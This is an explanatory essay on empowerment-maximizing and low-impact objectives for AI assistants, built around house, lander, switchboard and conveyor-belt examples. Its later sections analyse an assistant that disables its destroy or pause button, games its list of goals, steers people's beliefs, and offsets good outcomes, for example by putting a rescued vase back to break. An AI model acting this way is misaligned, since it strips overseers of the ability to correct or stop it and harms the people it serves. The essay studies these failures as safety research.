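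Nussbaum also sets a separate threshold for each capability, so that plenty of one doesn't excuse the lack of another. In the house example, separate thresholds would prevent the assistant from replacing the kitchen with a broom cupboard. But they require a list of what matters in a human life, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't need one. Floors also don't protect anything above them, whereas penalties do. With a floor at 1 bit, an assistant may reduce a resident from sixteen rooms to two for a trivial saving.

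Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows how to put something like a floor into an assistant's objective. The assistant has five aims in a fixed order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch as likely to work as it is now.
3. Say only true things.
4. Leave a set of auxiliary measures of the world where they are, in a version of attainable utility preservation based on the assistant's beliefs.
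5. Do the task.

The second and fourth aims take the present as their reference level and penalize change from it in either direction. Nayebi's proofs don't depend on which auxiliary measures the designer picks, so the designer could include measures of what people are able to do.

The objective is a weighted sum of the five aims. It works like a ranking because the task reward can't exceed a fixed bound B, and the weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for violating a higher aim. Nayebi gives the exact conditions the weights must meet. Suppose B is 1, the task has a weight of 1, and the designer wants to rule out changes of 0.1 or more in the auxiliary measures. The fourth aim then needs a weight above 2B/0.1, which is 20. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. To rule out changes as small as 0.05, the fourth aim would need a weight above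 40. If the task reward had no bound, as when an assistant earns a point for every loaf of bread without limit, no finite weights would be enough.

Nayebi proves that, with these weights and no errors, the best behaviour in a single round never violates the first four aims. A real system would make errors in learning what the aims mean and in planning. The probability of a violation is then at most C × ε, where ε combines the two kinds of error and C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is about 11, so a total error of 0.01 guarantees that violations happen in no more than 11% of rounds. Weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 lower that limit to about 0.5% for the same total error. But larger weights also magnify any mistake in learning the aims they apply to, so a designer can't make the guarantee as strong as they like just by raising the weights.

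The proofs also give little assurance that such an assistant does any good. Nayebi shows that an assistant can respect people's control over it and still leave them worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, the theorem assumes that the person always switches the assistant off when its proposed action would be worse than shutting down. That is hard for someone supervising a system that understands the consequences far better than they do.

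## Do more options always serve the person?

The absolute objective treats every new option as a gain for the person. The relative objective rests on the weaker assumption that losing options is a harm. Economists and philosophers debated the value of options decades before anyone proposed building it into an AI system. Their work shows how much one must accept to measure freedom by the number of options.

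### Three axioms that lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, where a menu is any set of options from which a person can pick one. They proposed three axioms for such a ranking.

| Axiom | What it requires | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between no-choice situations | All menus with a single option offer equal freedom | A resident who can reach only the kitchen is as free as one who can reach only the broom cupboard |
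| Strict monotonicity | Two options offer more freedom than either one alone | Kitchen and cupboard together beat the kitchen alone |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, never changes how they rank | If one resident is freer than another, this stays true when both also get a bathroom |

They proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is the one in which a menu offers more freedom exactly when it contains more options. They call this principle "naive".

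The proof starts from the first axiom, which makes the kitchen alone equal to the cupboard alone. By independence, adding the study to both makes kitchen and study equal to cupboard and study. The study alone also equals the bedroom alone, so adding the cupboard to both makes cupboard and study equal to cupboard and bedroom. Kitchen and study therefore equal cupboard and bedroom, and the same steps work for any two menus of the same size. Strict monotonicity ranks two options above one, and adding a shared option to both sides ranks three above two, and so on.

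When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment ranks menus the same way as counting options does, because the logarithm of the number of reachable futures rises whenever the number does. Anyone who uses empowerment in such a world therefore accepts all three axioms, including the first. The two measures differ when outcomes depend partly on chance. Pattanaik and Xu assume that people fully control which option they get, whereas empowerment falls when an action is less reliable, such as opening a door with a faulty lock.

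Independence is questionable because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one resident has a kitchen and another has a bedroom, and each gains a kitchen almost identical to the first resident's. Independence requires the two residents to remain equally free, although one now has two kitchens and the other has a kitchen and a bedroom. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed measuring the range of a menu instead, so that an option adds freedom only if it lies outside the span of the others. But if a thermostat offers 15 and 25 degrees, adding 20 would not count as an increase in freedom under this measure, though it may be the setting most people want.

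Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one contributes most to the result. The relaxed versions allow an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, and allow two unequal menus to become equal when both gain the same option. The only rankings that satisfy the relaxed axioms count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. These rankings all still treat a kitchen and a cupboard alike, because the first axiom requires it.

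A one-sided penalty with a reference level of 2 bits is a capped count of this kind, with the cap at four rooms. So a designer who switches from the absolute objective to a reference level still relies on the first axiom. A two-sided penalty also gives sixteen rooms a lower score than four, which violates the principle that an extra option never reduces freedom. Foster thinks few people would dispute it.

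### What the options are worth

Klemisch-Ahlert objects to the first axiom by comparing two options. One guarantees a person enough food and the basic liberties, while the other means starvation and severe restrictions. It is hard to believe that someone with only the second option is as free as someone with only the first. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that one can give each option its own weight and add up the weights without violating the other two axioms, but someone has to choose the weights. Sen (1987) had already concluded in *Freedom of Choice* that weighing different capabilities against one another is "inescapably evaluational", meaning it requires a judgement about what matters.

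Options could instead be judged by the person's own preferences. In standard economics, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so a resident who only ever wants the kitchen loses nothing if the assistant locks every other room. Sen rejects this because a person who fasts is able to eat and chooses not to, while a starving person has no such choice. If food becomes unavailable, the person who was fasting loses something real, the ability to fast, even though they eat no less than before. This supports keeping options that people don't use, but it matters which options are kept, because no substitute for the food would make fasting possible.

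Counting options has a better justification when the assistant doesn't know what the person prefers. Foster describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's approach, which assigns a probability to each preference the person might have and averages the value of the best option. If every possible preference is equally likely, this can reduce to counting. For example, suppose each room's value to the resident is a random number between 0 and 1. The best room is worth 0.50 on average with one room, 0.67 with two, 0.80 with four and 0.94 with sixteen. More rooms are always better, though the gains soon become small.

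The result depends on the assistant not knowing which rooms people like. Suppose it knows only that a broom cupboard is worth at most 0.1. Offering a cupboard alongside one ordinary room then raises the average from 0.500 to 0.502, while offering a second ordinary room raises it to 0.667. Even this crude knowledge makes counting rooms a poor guide. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* similarly assumes that people are equally likely to want any state of the world.

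These averages also rest on the assumption that an unwanted option does no harm because nobody has to take it. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of course notes, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" that this assumption is false. An unwanted option could do harm because comparing options takes time and effort, which Foster sets aside. Options also affect how other people behave. For example, a robber has a reason to threaten a shopkeeper only if the shopkeeper can open the safe.

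Dworkin also criticized the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. According to notes from another class, Pomona College's *Dworkin on choice*, Dworkin replied that most people want less liberty than this, since they favour limits on things such as drug use and pollution.

### Choices that give options up

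Choosing one option often means losing others, even when all of them are worth having. An assistant that values options can therefore get in the way of the choice.

Du and colleagues ran into this problem with their copilot for the Lunar Lander game. They tested weights for the empowerment bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and could prevent the player from landing. The bonus rewarded a wide spread of possible positions, and a craft that has landed presumably has fewer places to go. True empowerment over a short horizon would create much the same incentive.

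One reader of Jacob Cannell's essay on empowerment cited the copilot's hovering as evidence that human empowerment is unsafe to maximize. Cannell replied that the copilot worked well with the right weight on empowerment. But the researchers judged the weights by counting successful landings, which they could do because they knew what the player wanted. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal can't judge the weights this way.

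*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more serious example. Having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children. The paper describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment.

An assistant that maximizes a couple's options would lower its own score by taking away their ability to have a child, since that ability is one of their options. But if it scores their options at every later moment, and having a child reduces them overall, it does best when the couple keep the option of having a child but never use it. It would then have a reason to suggest every year that they wait another year.

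Another of Cannell's readers objected that people want fun and freedom from suffering for their own sake. Cannell had argued that evolution gave people drives such as curiosity and a taste for fun because these tend to lead to power. The reader accepted that the drives may have arisen this way, but denied that this means people ultimately want power. The reader's argument is stronger. Friendship may have helped our ancestors survive, but someone who spends an evening with a friend usually isn't trying to gain influence, and would not accept more influence in place of the friend.

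### Longer horizons

Cannell's main reply is that such cases use too short a horizon. Hovering looks good over a few seconds, but a real craft runs out of fuel, and a pilot who lands safely may live for many more years. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore land.

A longer horizon handles the lander case, but only because landing happens to lead to more options later. It doesn't help a pilot who wants to land somewhere with nothing to do afterwards. For the child, a longer horizon includes decades of family life, but whether those years add more bits than the lost holidays take away depends on which differences between futures the designer counts. If the assistant records where people travel but not how they bring up a child, having the child will look like a loss over any horizon. A designer who corrects this is using knowledge of what parents care about.

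An assistant with too long a horizon would also have people save money and never spend it, as one reader pointed out. Cannell answers that much spending only exchanges one kind of power for another. A trip in a deep-sea submarine, for example, costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell friends. Cannell accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is different, because it trades future options for pleasure, and suggests adjusting the assistant's patience to match people's own. But how much people will give up later for pleasure now is itself part of what they value.

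### Addiction, injury and human error

People often restrict their own options for safety. They put gates at the top of stairs and support limits on dangerous drugs. Cannell argues that these measures increase empowerment, because injury and addiction remove far more options than the restrictions do.

The formula for empowerment doesn't by itself justify removing a dangerous option. Suppose a small child on a landing can go into any of four rooms or step off the top of the stairs and end up in hospital. These five distinguishable futures give the child 2.32 bits of empowerment. A gate across the stairs removes one of them and leaves 2 bits. Empowerment is a maximum over all patterns of behaviour, so having a dangerous action available never lowers it, however unwisely the child is likely to use the stairs.

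An assistant that predicts the child's behaviour reaches a different answer. Suppose a child in hospital has 0 bits of empowerment from then on, and a child in any of the rooms keeps 2. If the assistant expects the child to step off one time in ten, it predicts an average of 1.8 bits at each later moment without the gate and 2 bits with it. The gain of 0.2 bits at each moment soon outweighs the 0.32 bits lost at the start. Cannell says that the assistant should use its own understanding of the world, not the child's, and that it doesn't need to model human irrationality. But to justify the gate, the assistant must predict that the child might fall, as well as know that a fall causes injury.

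Counting injuries as lost power can also make an assistant too cautious. A skiing trip with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that removes 2 bits of empowerment lowers expected empowerment by 0.002 bits. If the trip adds nothing lasting to the skier's options, an assistant that counts only options would advise against it. Most people would go anyway, because they enjoy skiing. To account for this, the assistant has to value enjoyment separately from options.

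Modeling human error helps address the assumption that nobody has to take an unwanted option. Foster points out that if the choice from the menu were random, adding a below-average option would make the person worse off, and if an enemy chose, adding options could hurt the person but never help. Someone who makes mistakes chooses partly at random, which is why Heitzig and Potham's assistant stops adding options to its menus at some point.

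But their formula for a single choice measures only how often people miss what they wanted, not what they get instead. It counts picking the wrong dessert the same as picking the wrong medicine, unless the mistake also reduces the person's later power. The assistant must also tell a mistake from an unusual wish. If someone gives up a well-paid job to join a monastery, the number of options they lose doesn't show whether they made a mistake. One of Cannell's readers argued that modelling human irrationality is most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

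### Beliefs about what people want

The remaining reply is to let the assistant use some information about the person's goals. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer goals accurately, and they propose combining empowerment with goal inference.

Suppose a couple have applied to adopt a child, and the assistant considers five goals they might have: raising a child, or spending the next year in one of four distant places. If the assistant helps them complete the adoption, they are certain to be able to raise a child and have a 20% chance of being able to spend the year in whichever place they might want. If it lets the application lapse, they cannot raise a child but are certain to be able to spend the year in whichever place they want. The assistant scores each action by the couple's average chance of reaching their goal, weighted by how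 likely it thinks each goal is.

| Belief that they want a child | Score for helping | Score for letting it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the same as each other goal | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50%, the rest shared equally | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 90%, the rest shared equally | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The assistant helps once it is more than about 44% sure that the couple want a child. The application should make it far surer than that, and the couple can also simply tell it. This reply works better than the others, but it does so by moving towards goal inference. When the assistant considers all five goals equally likely, it treats them alike, and when it is certain of one, it pursues that one. In between, it can make the same errors as goal inference, such as leaving the true goal off the list.

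So each reply needs some information about what people value, though the amount varies a good deal. An assistant putting up the stair gate needs little more than a prediction of behaviour and the knowledge that children shouldn't get hurt, while one supporting a couple who want a child needs to know something about that couple. The objective can still be useful when the assistant knows very little and the person isn't giving anything up, such as when heavy blocks trap someone and the assistant doesn't know where they want to go.

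### What a reference level changes

An assistant that holds people's options at a reference level has less reason to keep adding to them. This fits what *Do we have too much choice* calls the Sufficiency View, which holds that more choice matters only up to a level close to what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have today. Its supporters typically argue that choice beyond that level improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy. For people far below the level, though, the view favours expanding their options, so it doesn't justify holding everyone at what they have now.

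A reference level can still work against people who give up options. Suppose the couple could travel to sixteen places before the adoption and four afterwards, and the assistant counts only destinations. Their empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2. With λ at 1 and their starting state as the reference, an assistant that helps them adopt loses 2 points, the same penalty it would get for confining someone with four rooms to one. It will help only if the reward for the task is more than 2 points. With a floor at 3 bits, it could not help at all, however much the couple want the child. A floor at 1 bit would let it help but would protect people much less.

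Non-obstruction handles this case better because it compares what the couple could achieve with and without the assistant for each goal they might have had at the outset. An assistant that helps with an adoption only when asked makes them better able to have a child and takes nothing from them if they would rather travel, since they wouldn't ask. Non-obstruction doesn't count the options they have left after choosing. A designer could similarly change a penalty or a floor to ignore losses that result from people's own decisions.

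The designer would then have to specify which decisions are people's own. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She may have chosen freely, or society may have removed engineering from her options because she is a woman. A local chieftain may have pressed her into teaching, or an official may have made the choice for her. She has the same job in every case, but an assistant designed to ignore losses from people's own decisions should ignore hers only if she chose freely. It could not determine that by counting the careers still open to her.

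## Would a powerful maximizer remake the world?

An assistant that overvalues options can do only limited harm if all it can do is open and close doors. Critics of the absolute objective worry about an assistant that can do much more. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A world that gives people more distinguishable futures always scores higher, so the assistant never reaches a point where it has done enough.
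2. Whatever is random, fixed or otherwise outside people's control keeps the score below what it could be.
3. A capable enough assistant could raise the score by changing those things, which include people's surroundings, their institutions and the people themselves.

### What counts as a shortfall

The second step covers two cases. Some things outside people's control don't reduce their empowerment, but controlling them would add bits. A resident who can choose among four rooms has 2 bits whether or not it rains, because rain doesn't affect which room they end up in. If they could also choose between sun and rain, they would have 3 bits, so an assistant under the absolute objective has a reason to build a machine that controls the weather. Other things make the effects of people's actions less predictable, which lowers their empowerment directly.

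| Situation | Empowerment now, in bits | Possible change | Empowerment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident has four rooms, and the weather is sunny or rainy | 2 | The resident chooses the weather | 3 |
| The resident can apply to extend the house, and the council unpredictably approves half of all applications | 0.32 | The council approves every application | 1 |
| The resident calls on one of two friends each evening, and each friend is out half the time | 0.5 | The friends are always in | 1 |

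In the last two rows, the noise comes from other people making their own decisions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that unpredictable agents can lower the empowerment of an agent that interacts with them. The effect on the formula is the same whether the noise comes from a friend with other plans or from a faulty lock.

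An assistant could often raise the score more gently. If it told the resident which friends were in, average empowerment would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 bits. Salge and colleagues similarly note that what looks like noise to an agent may be a part of the world it hasn't explored. But in this example, information provides only half the possible gain. The assistant can gain the other quarter of a bit only if the friends stay at home.

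Heitzig and Potham's individual power, which counts the goals a person can reach, gives the assistant an even stronger reason to remove chance, as they intend. Suppose the resident has only two possible goals, an evening with one friend and an evening with the other. With ζ = 2, the resident has −1 bit of power now and would have 1 bit if the friends were always in, a gain of 2 bits instead of 0.5. The friends would lose power, but that would count against the change only if the assistant serves them too.

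People's mistakes also reduce their power under this measure. Heitzig and Potham note that if people's error rate depends on their circumstances, the assistant has an incentive to create circumstances in which they err less. With the 19-option menu from their model of human error, raising β from 3 to 5 increases the chance of picking the wanted option from 53% to 89%, and individual power from 2.40 to 3.92 bits. Better education might achieve this, but so might a drug that makes people single-minded. The formula scores both the same if they have the same effect on errors.

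The first step of the argument needs a qualification, because empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. If the assistant gains 1 point for each bit of empowerment and loses 0.01 points on some other aim for each room it builds, it stops at about 144 rooms. But a more capable assistant can probably build with less loss to its other aim, and if it lost only 0.0001 points per room, it would stop at about 14,400. An assistant that maximizes empowerment alone has no other aim to limit how much it builds.

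### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Salge and colleagues tested on a small scale whether agents that maximize their own empowerment, rather than a person's, restructure their world. The agents act in a three-dimensional grid of blocks inspired by Minecraft. On each turn, an agent can move, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. For each possible action, the agent uses an exact model of the world to simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, and counts the different places where they end. It then takes the action with the highest count.

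The researchers put three kinds of agent into identical worlds and let each act for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and built staircases from the earth. A flying agent dug out the middle of its world and destroyed the blocks. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left everything as it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging, so it kept the option to dig without using it.

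The flying agent destroyed the earth because its score depended only on its own position, so the blocks were just obstacles. The climber and the flyer each produced a world that suited it better than it suited the other agent. An assistant working for people would presumably rebuild their surroundings to suit its model of what they can do and perceive, and would build any mistakes in that model into the surroundings.

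The researchers also added lava, which kills an agent that stands next to it. An agent on the smaller side of a lava stream usually built a bridge to the larger side, although it compared only the states one action ahead. When lava spread from a corner, agents with the same starting position ended up on small islands, in sealed tunnels or behind dams, depending on which random sequences they sampled. No agent died in about 50 trials. People would want this resourcefulness during a flood, but the designers could not have predicted from the objective alone which structure an agent would build, even though they knew the world completely.

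The experiments support the claim that an agent needs no specific instruction to rebuild its surroundings. They are much weaker evidence that it would never stop. The climber's score levelled off after about 700 turns, when the climber had a staircase to the top of a world only eight blocks high.

### The toggle board

Staircases are at least useful to the agent that builds them, but useless things can also score highly on empowerment. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, an assistant decides whether a person can operate a set of doors or a board of seven useless switches. The doors lead to the person's four goals, which are rooms the person can enter but not leave. Over three steps, the switches score 9 bits and the doors score 3.70.

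Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the useless board can win by any margin, and give the scores for any number of goals N, switches m and steps T:

- Switchboard: T × log₂(m + 1)
- Working interface: log₂(N × T + 1)

The first score grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second only with its logarithm. For four goals the formulas give these results:

| Steps | Board with seven switches, in bits | Working interface, in bits | Fewest switches with which a board scores higher |
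|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.32 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.70 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.36 | 1 |

With a ten-step horizon, one useless switch outweighs four goals. Cannell recommends longer horizons to fix other failures of empowerment, but they make this one worse.

Part of the gap comes from the rule that people can't leave a room. If they could walk between rooms, the working interface would score 6.41 bits over three steps, and a board would need four switches to beat it. The original definition of empowerment, which counts only final states, also gives the seven-switch board a higher score than the interface, 6 bits to 2.32.

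The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the real world resembles it in that an assistant could let people control far more things than they want to control. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

Effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, avoids the failure at first. Someone who keeps trying the doors while only the switches respond has no effect, so the board scores zero. The working interface scores 2 bits if the four goals are equally likely. But a person who can't get into any room may start playing with the switches. If they choose at random among the eight effective possibilities at each step, the board scores 9 bits again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that maximizing this kind of information requires random behaviour, which is the opposite of pursuing a goal. An assistant that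 could influence people's habits would therefore have a reason to encourage aimless ones.

### Gaming the list of goals

Counting goals removes the failure on the toggle board. The switchboard reduces every capability to zero, so it gets the worst possible individual power, while the working interface gets 2 bits. However, an assistant can game the list of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion paper examines this problem and a repair to the system's architecture. That paper does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the problem is or whether the repair works.

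The toggle board suggests one way this might happen. Its seven switches have 128 possible settings, 64 of which a person can reach within three steps. If each setting counted as a goal, the board would give that person 6 bits of power. An assistant that could edit the list of goals, or persuade people to care about the settings, could therefore raise its score without helping anyone reach a goal they already had. If designers fixed the list in advance, it would leave out goals that people form later.

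As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. This leaves no separate list of goals to manipulate, but it makes the useless switches count again. If we ignore delay, the seven-switch board scores 9.19 bits over three steps and the working interface scores 4.81.

Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could give the assistant a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly in the part that predicts human behaviour. In the menu example, if the assistant's model wrongly showed β rising from 3 to 5, the assistant would record a gain of 1.52 bits even though nobody had become better at choosing.

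### The limits of soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham's main protection against such errors is soft maximization. How much it helps depends on β_r, the strength of the assistant's preference for better scores, and on the size of the error. If one action scores d bits more than another, the assistant takes it 2^(β_r × d) times as often.

| Difference in score | How many times as often, β_r = 1 | How many times as often, β_r = 5 |
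|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | 1,024 |
| 5.30 bits, the seven-switch board's lead in empowerment | 39 | About 95 million |

When the assistant has only two actions and β_r = 5, an error of 2 bits is enough to make it behave almost like a full maximizer. Heitzig and Potham used β_r = 5 in their 2025 grid-world experiment, with the stated aim of avoiding over-optimization.

A lower β_r makes the assistant less useful. Suppose one action really is 2 bits better than each of a hundred alternatives. The assistant takes it less than 4% of the time at β_r = 1, compared with 91% at β_r = 5.

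No fixed value of β_r protects against errors of every size either. With 1,000 switches, the board's lead over the working interface grows to 26.2 bits. A soft maximizer with β_r as low as 0.5 would still choose the board almost 9,000 times as often as the interface. Soft maximization helps with small errors in the score, but a more capable assistant can find or create situations where the errors are large.

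### Pausing and destroying the assistant

People would want to be able to stop an assistant that began to remake the world in ways they disliked. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which a person has one button to pause and resume the assistant and another to destroy it. The assistant controls whether each button works.

A working button adds 1 bit to the person's power because it gives them one more thing to decide. But the person has y bits of power with the assistant's help and only x bits without it. They lose the difference while the assistant is paused, and they lose it permanently if the assistant is destroyed.

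Heitzig and Potham conclude that, for most parameter values, a fully maximizing assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the person to hardly ever use it. It also disables the pause button if it expects the person to pause it too often, or if its help is worth too much. In their numerical example, y is 100 bits and x is 90, and the assistant leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven.

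That figure appears to rest on a slip in the proof. With one person and the inequality parameters set to 1, the paper's objective scores a state with I bits of power as −2^(−I), but the proof uses −1/I. With the objective's own formula, the assistant prefers a working pause button to none only if the chance of a pause at each step is below

1 / (γ_r × (2^(y − x) − 1))

where γ_r is the weight it gives to the next step relative to the present one. For γ_r = 0.99, as in the example, the limits are as follows:

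| Power lost during a pause, in bits | Highest chance of a pause that the assistant accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The assistant still permits pausing when its help is modest or pauses are rare, but its tolerance for pauses falls much faster as it becomes more useful. In the example with a 10-bit loss, the limit is about one in a thousand instead of one in eleven. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in 2025 that an assistant that considers itself very empowering might disable its pause button.

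The assistant in this model values the pause button only as one more option and doesn't consider that people may want to pause it because something has gone wrong. It also relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, so one that greatly overestimated its usefulness would be especially likely to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham propose including a small chance that the assistant turns against people, which might make it value the button more, but the proof doesn't include this.

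Heitzig and Potham also conjecture that the assistant might gain power without aiming to. For example, it might do research to help people and tell them everything it finds, but some of the findings might make sense only to the assistant. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. It would at least make the assistant harder to supervise.

They also conjecture that the assistant might give people false expectations of one another, as in their example of two people deciding whether to cooperate. The assistant would then be changing people's beliefs instead of their surroundings, which may often be easier. No proof or experiment supports either conjecture.

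### What a reference level would change

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that empowerment can favour a useless arrangement by any margin, and in the block worlds agents rebuild their surroundings for their own benefit. The claim that an assistant would rebuild institutions or alter people is an extrapolation, since nobody has given this objective to a system capable of either. It is reasonable for an assistant that fully maximizes empowerment and has no other aims, because it would by definition take any gain it could find. It is less convincing for one that receives empowerment as a small bonus, like Du and colleagues' copilot.

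A reference level removes the reward for these gains, but a one-sided penalty on total empowerment doesn't prevent the assistant from installing the switchboard. If the reference level is the working interface's 3.70 bits, the board's 9 bits bring no penalty, so an assistant could install it whenever that helped with its task. If the penalty were two-sided, with λ at 1, it would be 5.30 points. A one-sided penalty that compares goals separately would also penalize the board, because the person loses all four goals.

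Heitzig and Potham also describe a more specific version of their floor, for an assistant that otherwise helps a particular person. The assistant may take an action only if it expects long-term human power to be at least as high as if power stayed at its present level indefinitely. This would rule out the switchboard as long as the switchboard's settings are not on the list of goals.

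## Can a reference level avoid freezing the world?

An assistant that loses points whenever people's options depart from a reference level gains nothing by remaking the world. But it may have a reason to stop people from changing the world themselves. That depends on which reference level the designers choose and on whether the penalty counts increases in people's options as well as decreases.

### A house that decays and a house that grows

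Suppose that without repairs, two of the resident's four rooms will become unusable this winter, reducing the resident's empowerment from 2 bits to 1. In a second case, the house needs no repairs, and the resident builds an extension that brings it to eight rooms, raising empowerment to 3 bits. The table gives the penalties for λ = 1, with the two-sided penalty first in each cell and the one-sided penalty second.

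| What the assistant does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the two rooms decay | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Repairs them | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Leaves the extension standing | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Demolishes the extension | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

If the reference is the starting state, the assistant has a good reason to repair the house. But a two-sided penalty also gives it a reason to demolish the extension, because that returns the resident to 2 bits. A one-sided penalty removes that reason but still permits the demolition, so an assistant that needed bricks for its task could take them from the new rooms.

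An inaction reference protects the extension because the resident would have built it anyway. It also lets the assistant ignore the decay, and with a two-sided penalty the assistant loses a point for a repair the resident would welcome. The one-sided inaction penalty does best here because it never penalizes repair or growth, though it gives the assistant no reason to repair anything unless someone asks.

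That result assumes the resident would have built the extension without the assistant. If the resident found the time only because the assistant had taken over the housework, the inaction reference stays at 2 bits and protects the extension as poorly as the starting-state reference did.

A one-sided penalty can also block changes in which people give something up. If the resident wants to knock two of the four rooms into one, their empowerment will fall from 2 bits to 1.58. Measured from the starting state, the assistant loses 0.42 points by letting this happen, so it has a reason to stop them.

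### Slow erosion

The last two columns of the table match only because the assistant had done nothing beforehand. They differ once the effects of its own actions accumulate, because stepwise inaction includes all earlier damage in its baseline.

Suppose a person in a town has 1,000 options, and each step of the assistant's task removes 1% of the remaining options. About half are left after 69 steps, and about 37% after 100. Each step reduces the person's empowerment by only 0.0145 bits, so with λ at 1 the assistant continues as long as each step earns it more than 0.0145 points.

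Over the 100 steps it incurs a total penalty of 1.45 points. Under an inaction reference it would be penalized at every step for the whole loss so far, for a total of about 73 points. A designer could make λ fifty times larger to compensate, but then the penalty for every harmless one-off change would also be fifty times larger. A rule that allowed losses of up to 1% per step would not penalize the erosion at all.

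### Interference

Researchers call it *interference* when an assistant stops a change that is none of its business. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define an assistant as having an incentive to interfere if it can score better by departing from the default course of action even when it has no task to pursue.

The sushi world, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry diner, tests whether a robot will freeze the world around it. In the 2018 version, the robot needed the same number of steps to reach its goal whether or not it took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that a robot with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time. When they added a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, the robot took the dish. With either of the inaction references, it went straight to its goal.

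Making the penalty one-sided made little difference in this world, because eating the sushi removes options by leaving nobody able to do anything else with it. The simplest penalty, on the difficulty of returning to the starting state, didn't cause interference either, but only because the robot could never return, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever it did.

### Offsetting

An inaction reference has the opposite fault, because it can lead an assistant to undo good that it has just done, which researchers call *offsetting*. Suppose the resident offers the assistant 5 points for repairing the two decaying rooms, and 20 steps remain after the repair. The inaction reference is 1 bit, the level in the decayed house, so a two-sided penalty subtracts 1 point for every step that the house stays repaired. The assistant ends up with 5 − 20 = −15 points if it leaves the rooms repaired, but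 5 − 1 = 4 points if it wrecks them one step later.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world to test for this. A vase rides along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. With an inaction reference and a two-sided penalty, the robot took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. One-sided relative reachability led to the same behaviour when it counted delays as losses, because rescuing the vase makes every state with a broken vase take longer to reach. When it counted only permanent losses, the robot didn't put the vase back. With a stepwise reference, none of the penalties caused this offsetting.

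Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a larger version of the problem, in which a system told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might do so and then arrange enough other deaths to keep the annual number the same. Naiff and Goel add that offsetting does more harm the longer the assistant waits, because other people will have made decisions that rely on the change. For example, a resident who moves a grandparent into a repaired room and then loses the room is worse off than one who never had it.

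### Delayed harm

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting, but sometimes an assistant should undo what it has done. Suppose it has to open a valve to test the pipes, and the open valve will flood two rooms unless someone closes it. The simplest stepwise penalty doesn't count this harm, because the flood comes later, when it is already part of the default. Designers therefore have the assistant forecast what would follow if it did nothing more. It then loses 1 point when it opens the valve, for the two rooms that would flood.

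But the assistant loses that point whether or not it closes the valve afterwards. Once the water is running, doing nothing leads to a flooded house, so the reference for the next step is 1 bit, and leaving the valve open incurs no further penalty. Under a one-sided penalty, closing the valve incurs none either, so the assistant has no reason to prevent the flood. Under a two-sided penalty, closing it loses another point, which gives the assistant a reason to let the house flood.

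Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A self-driving car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian brings no further penalty, but braking probably does. An inaction reference that starts before the journey would give the car a reason to brake.

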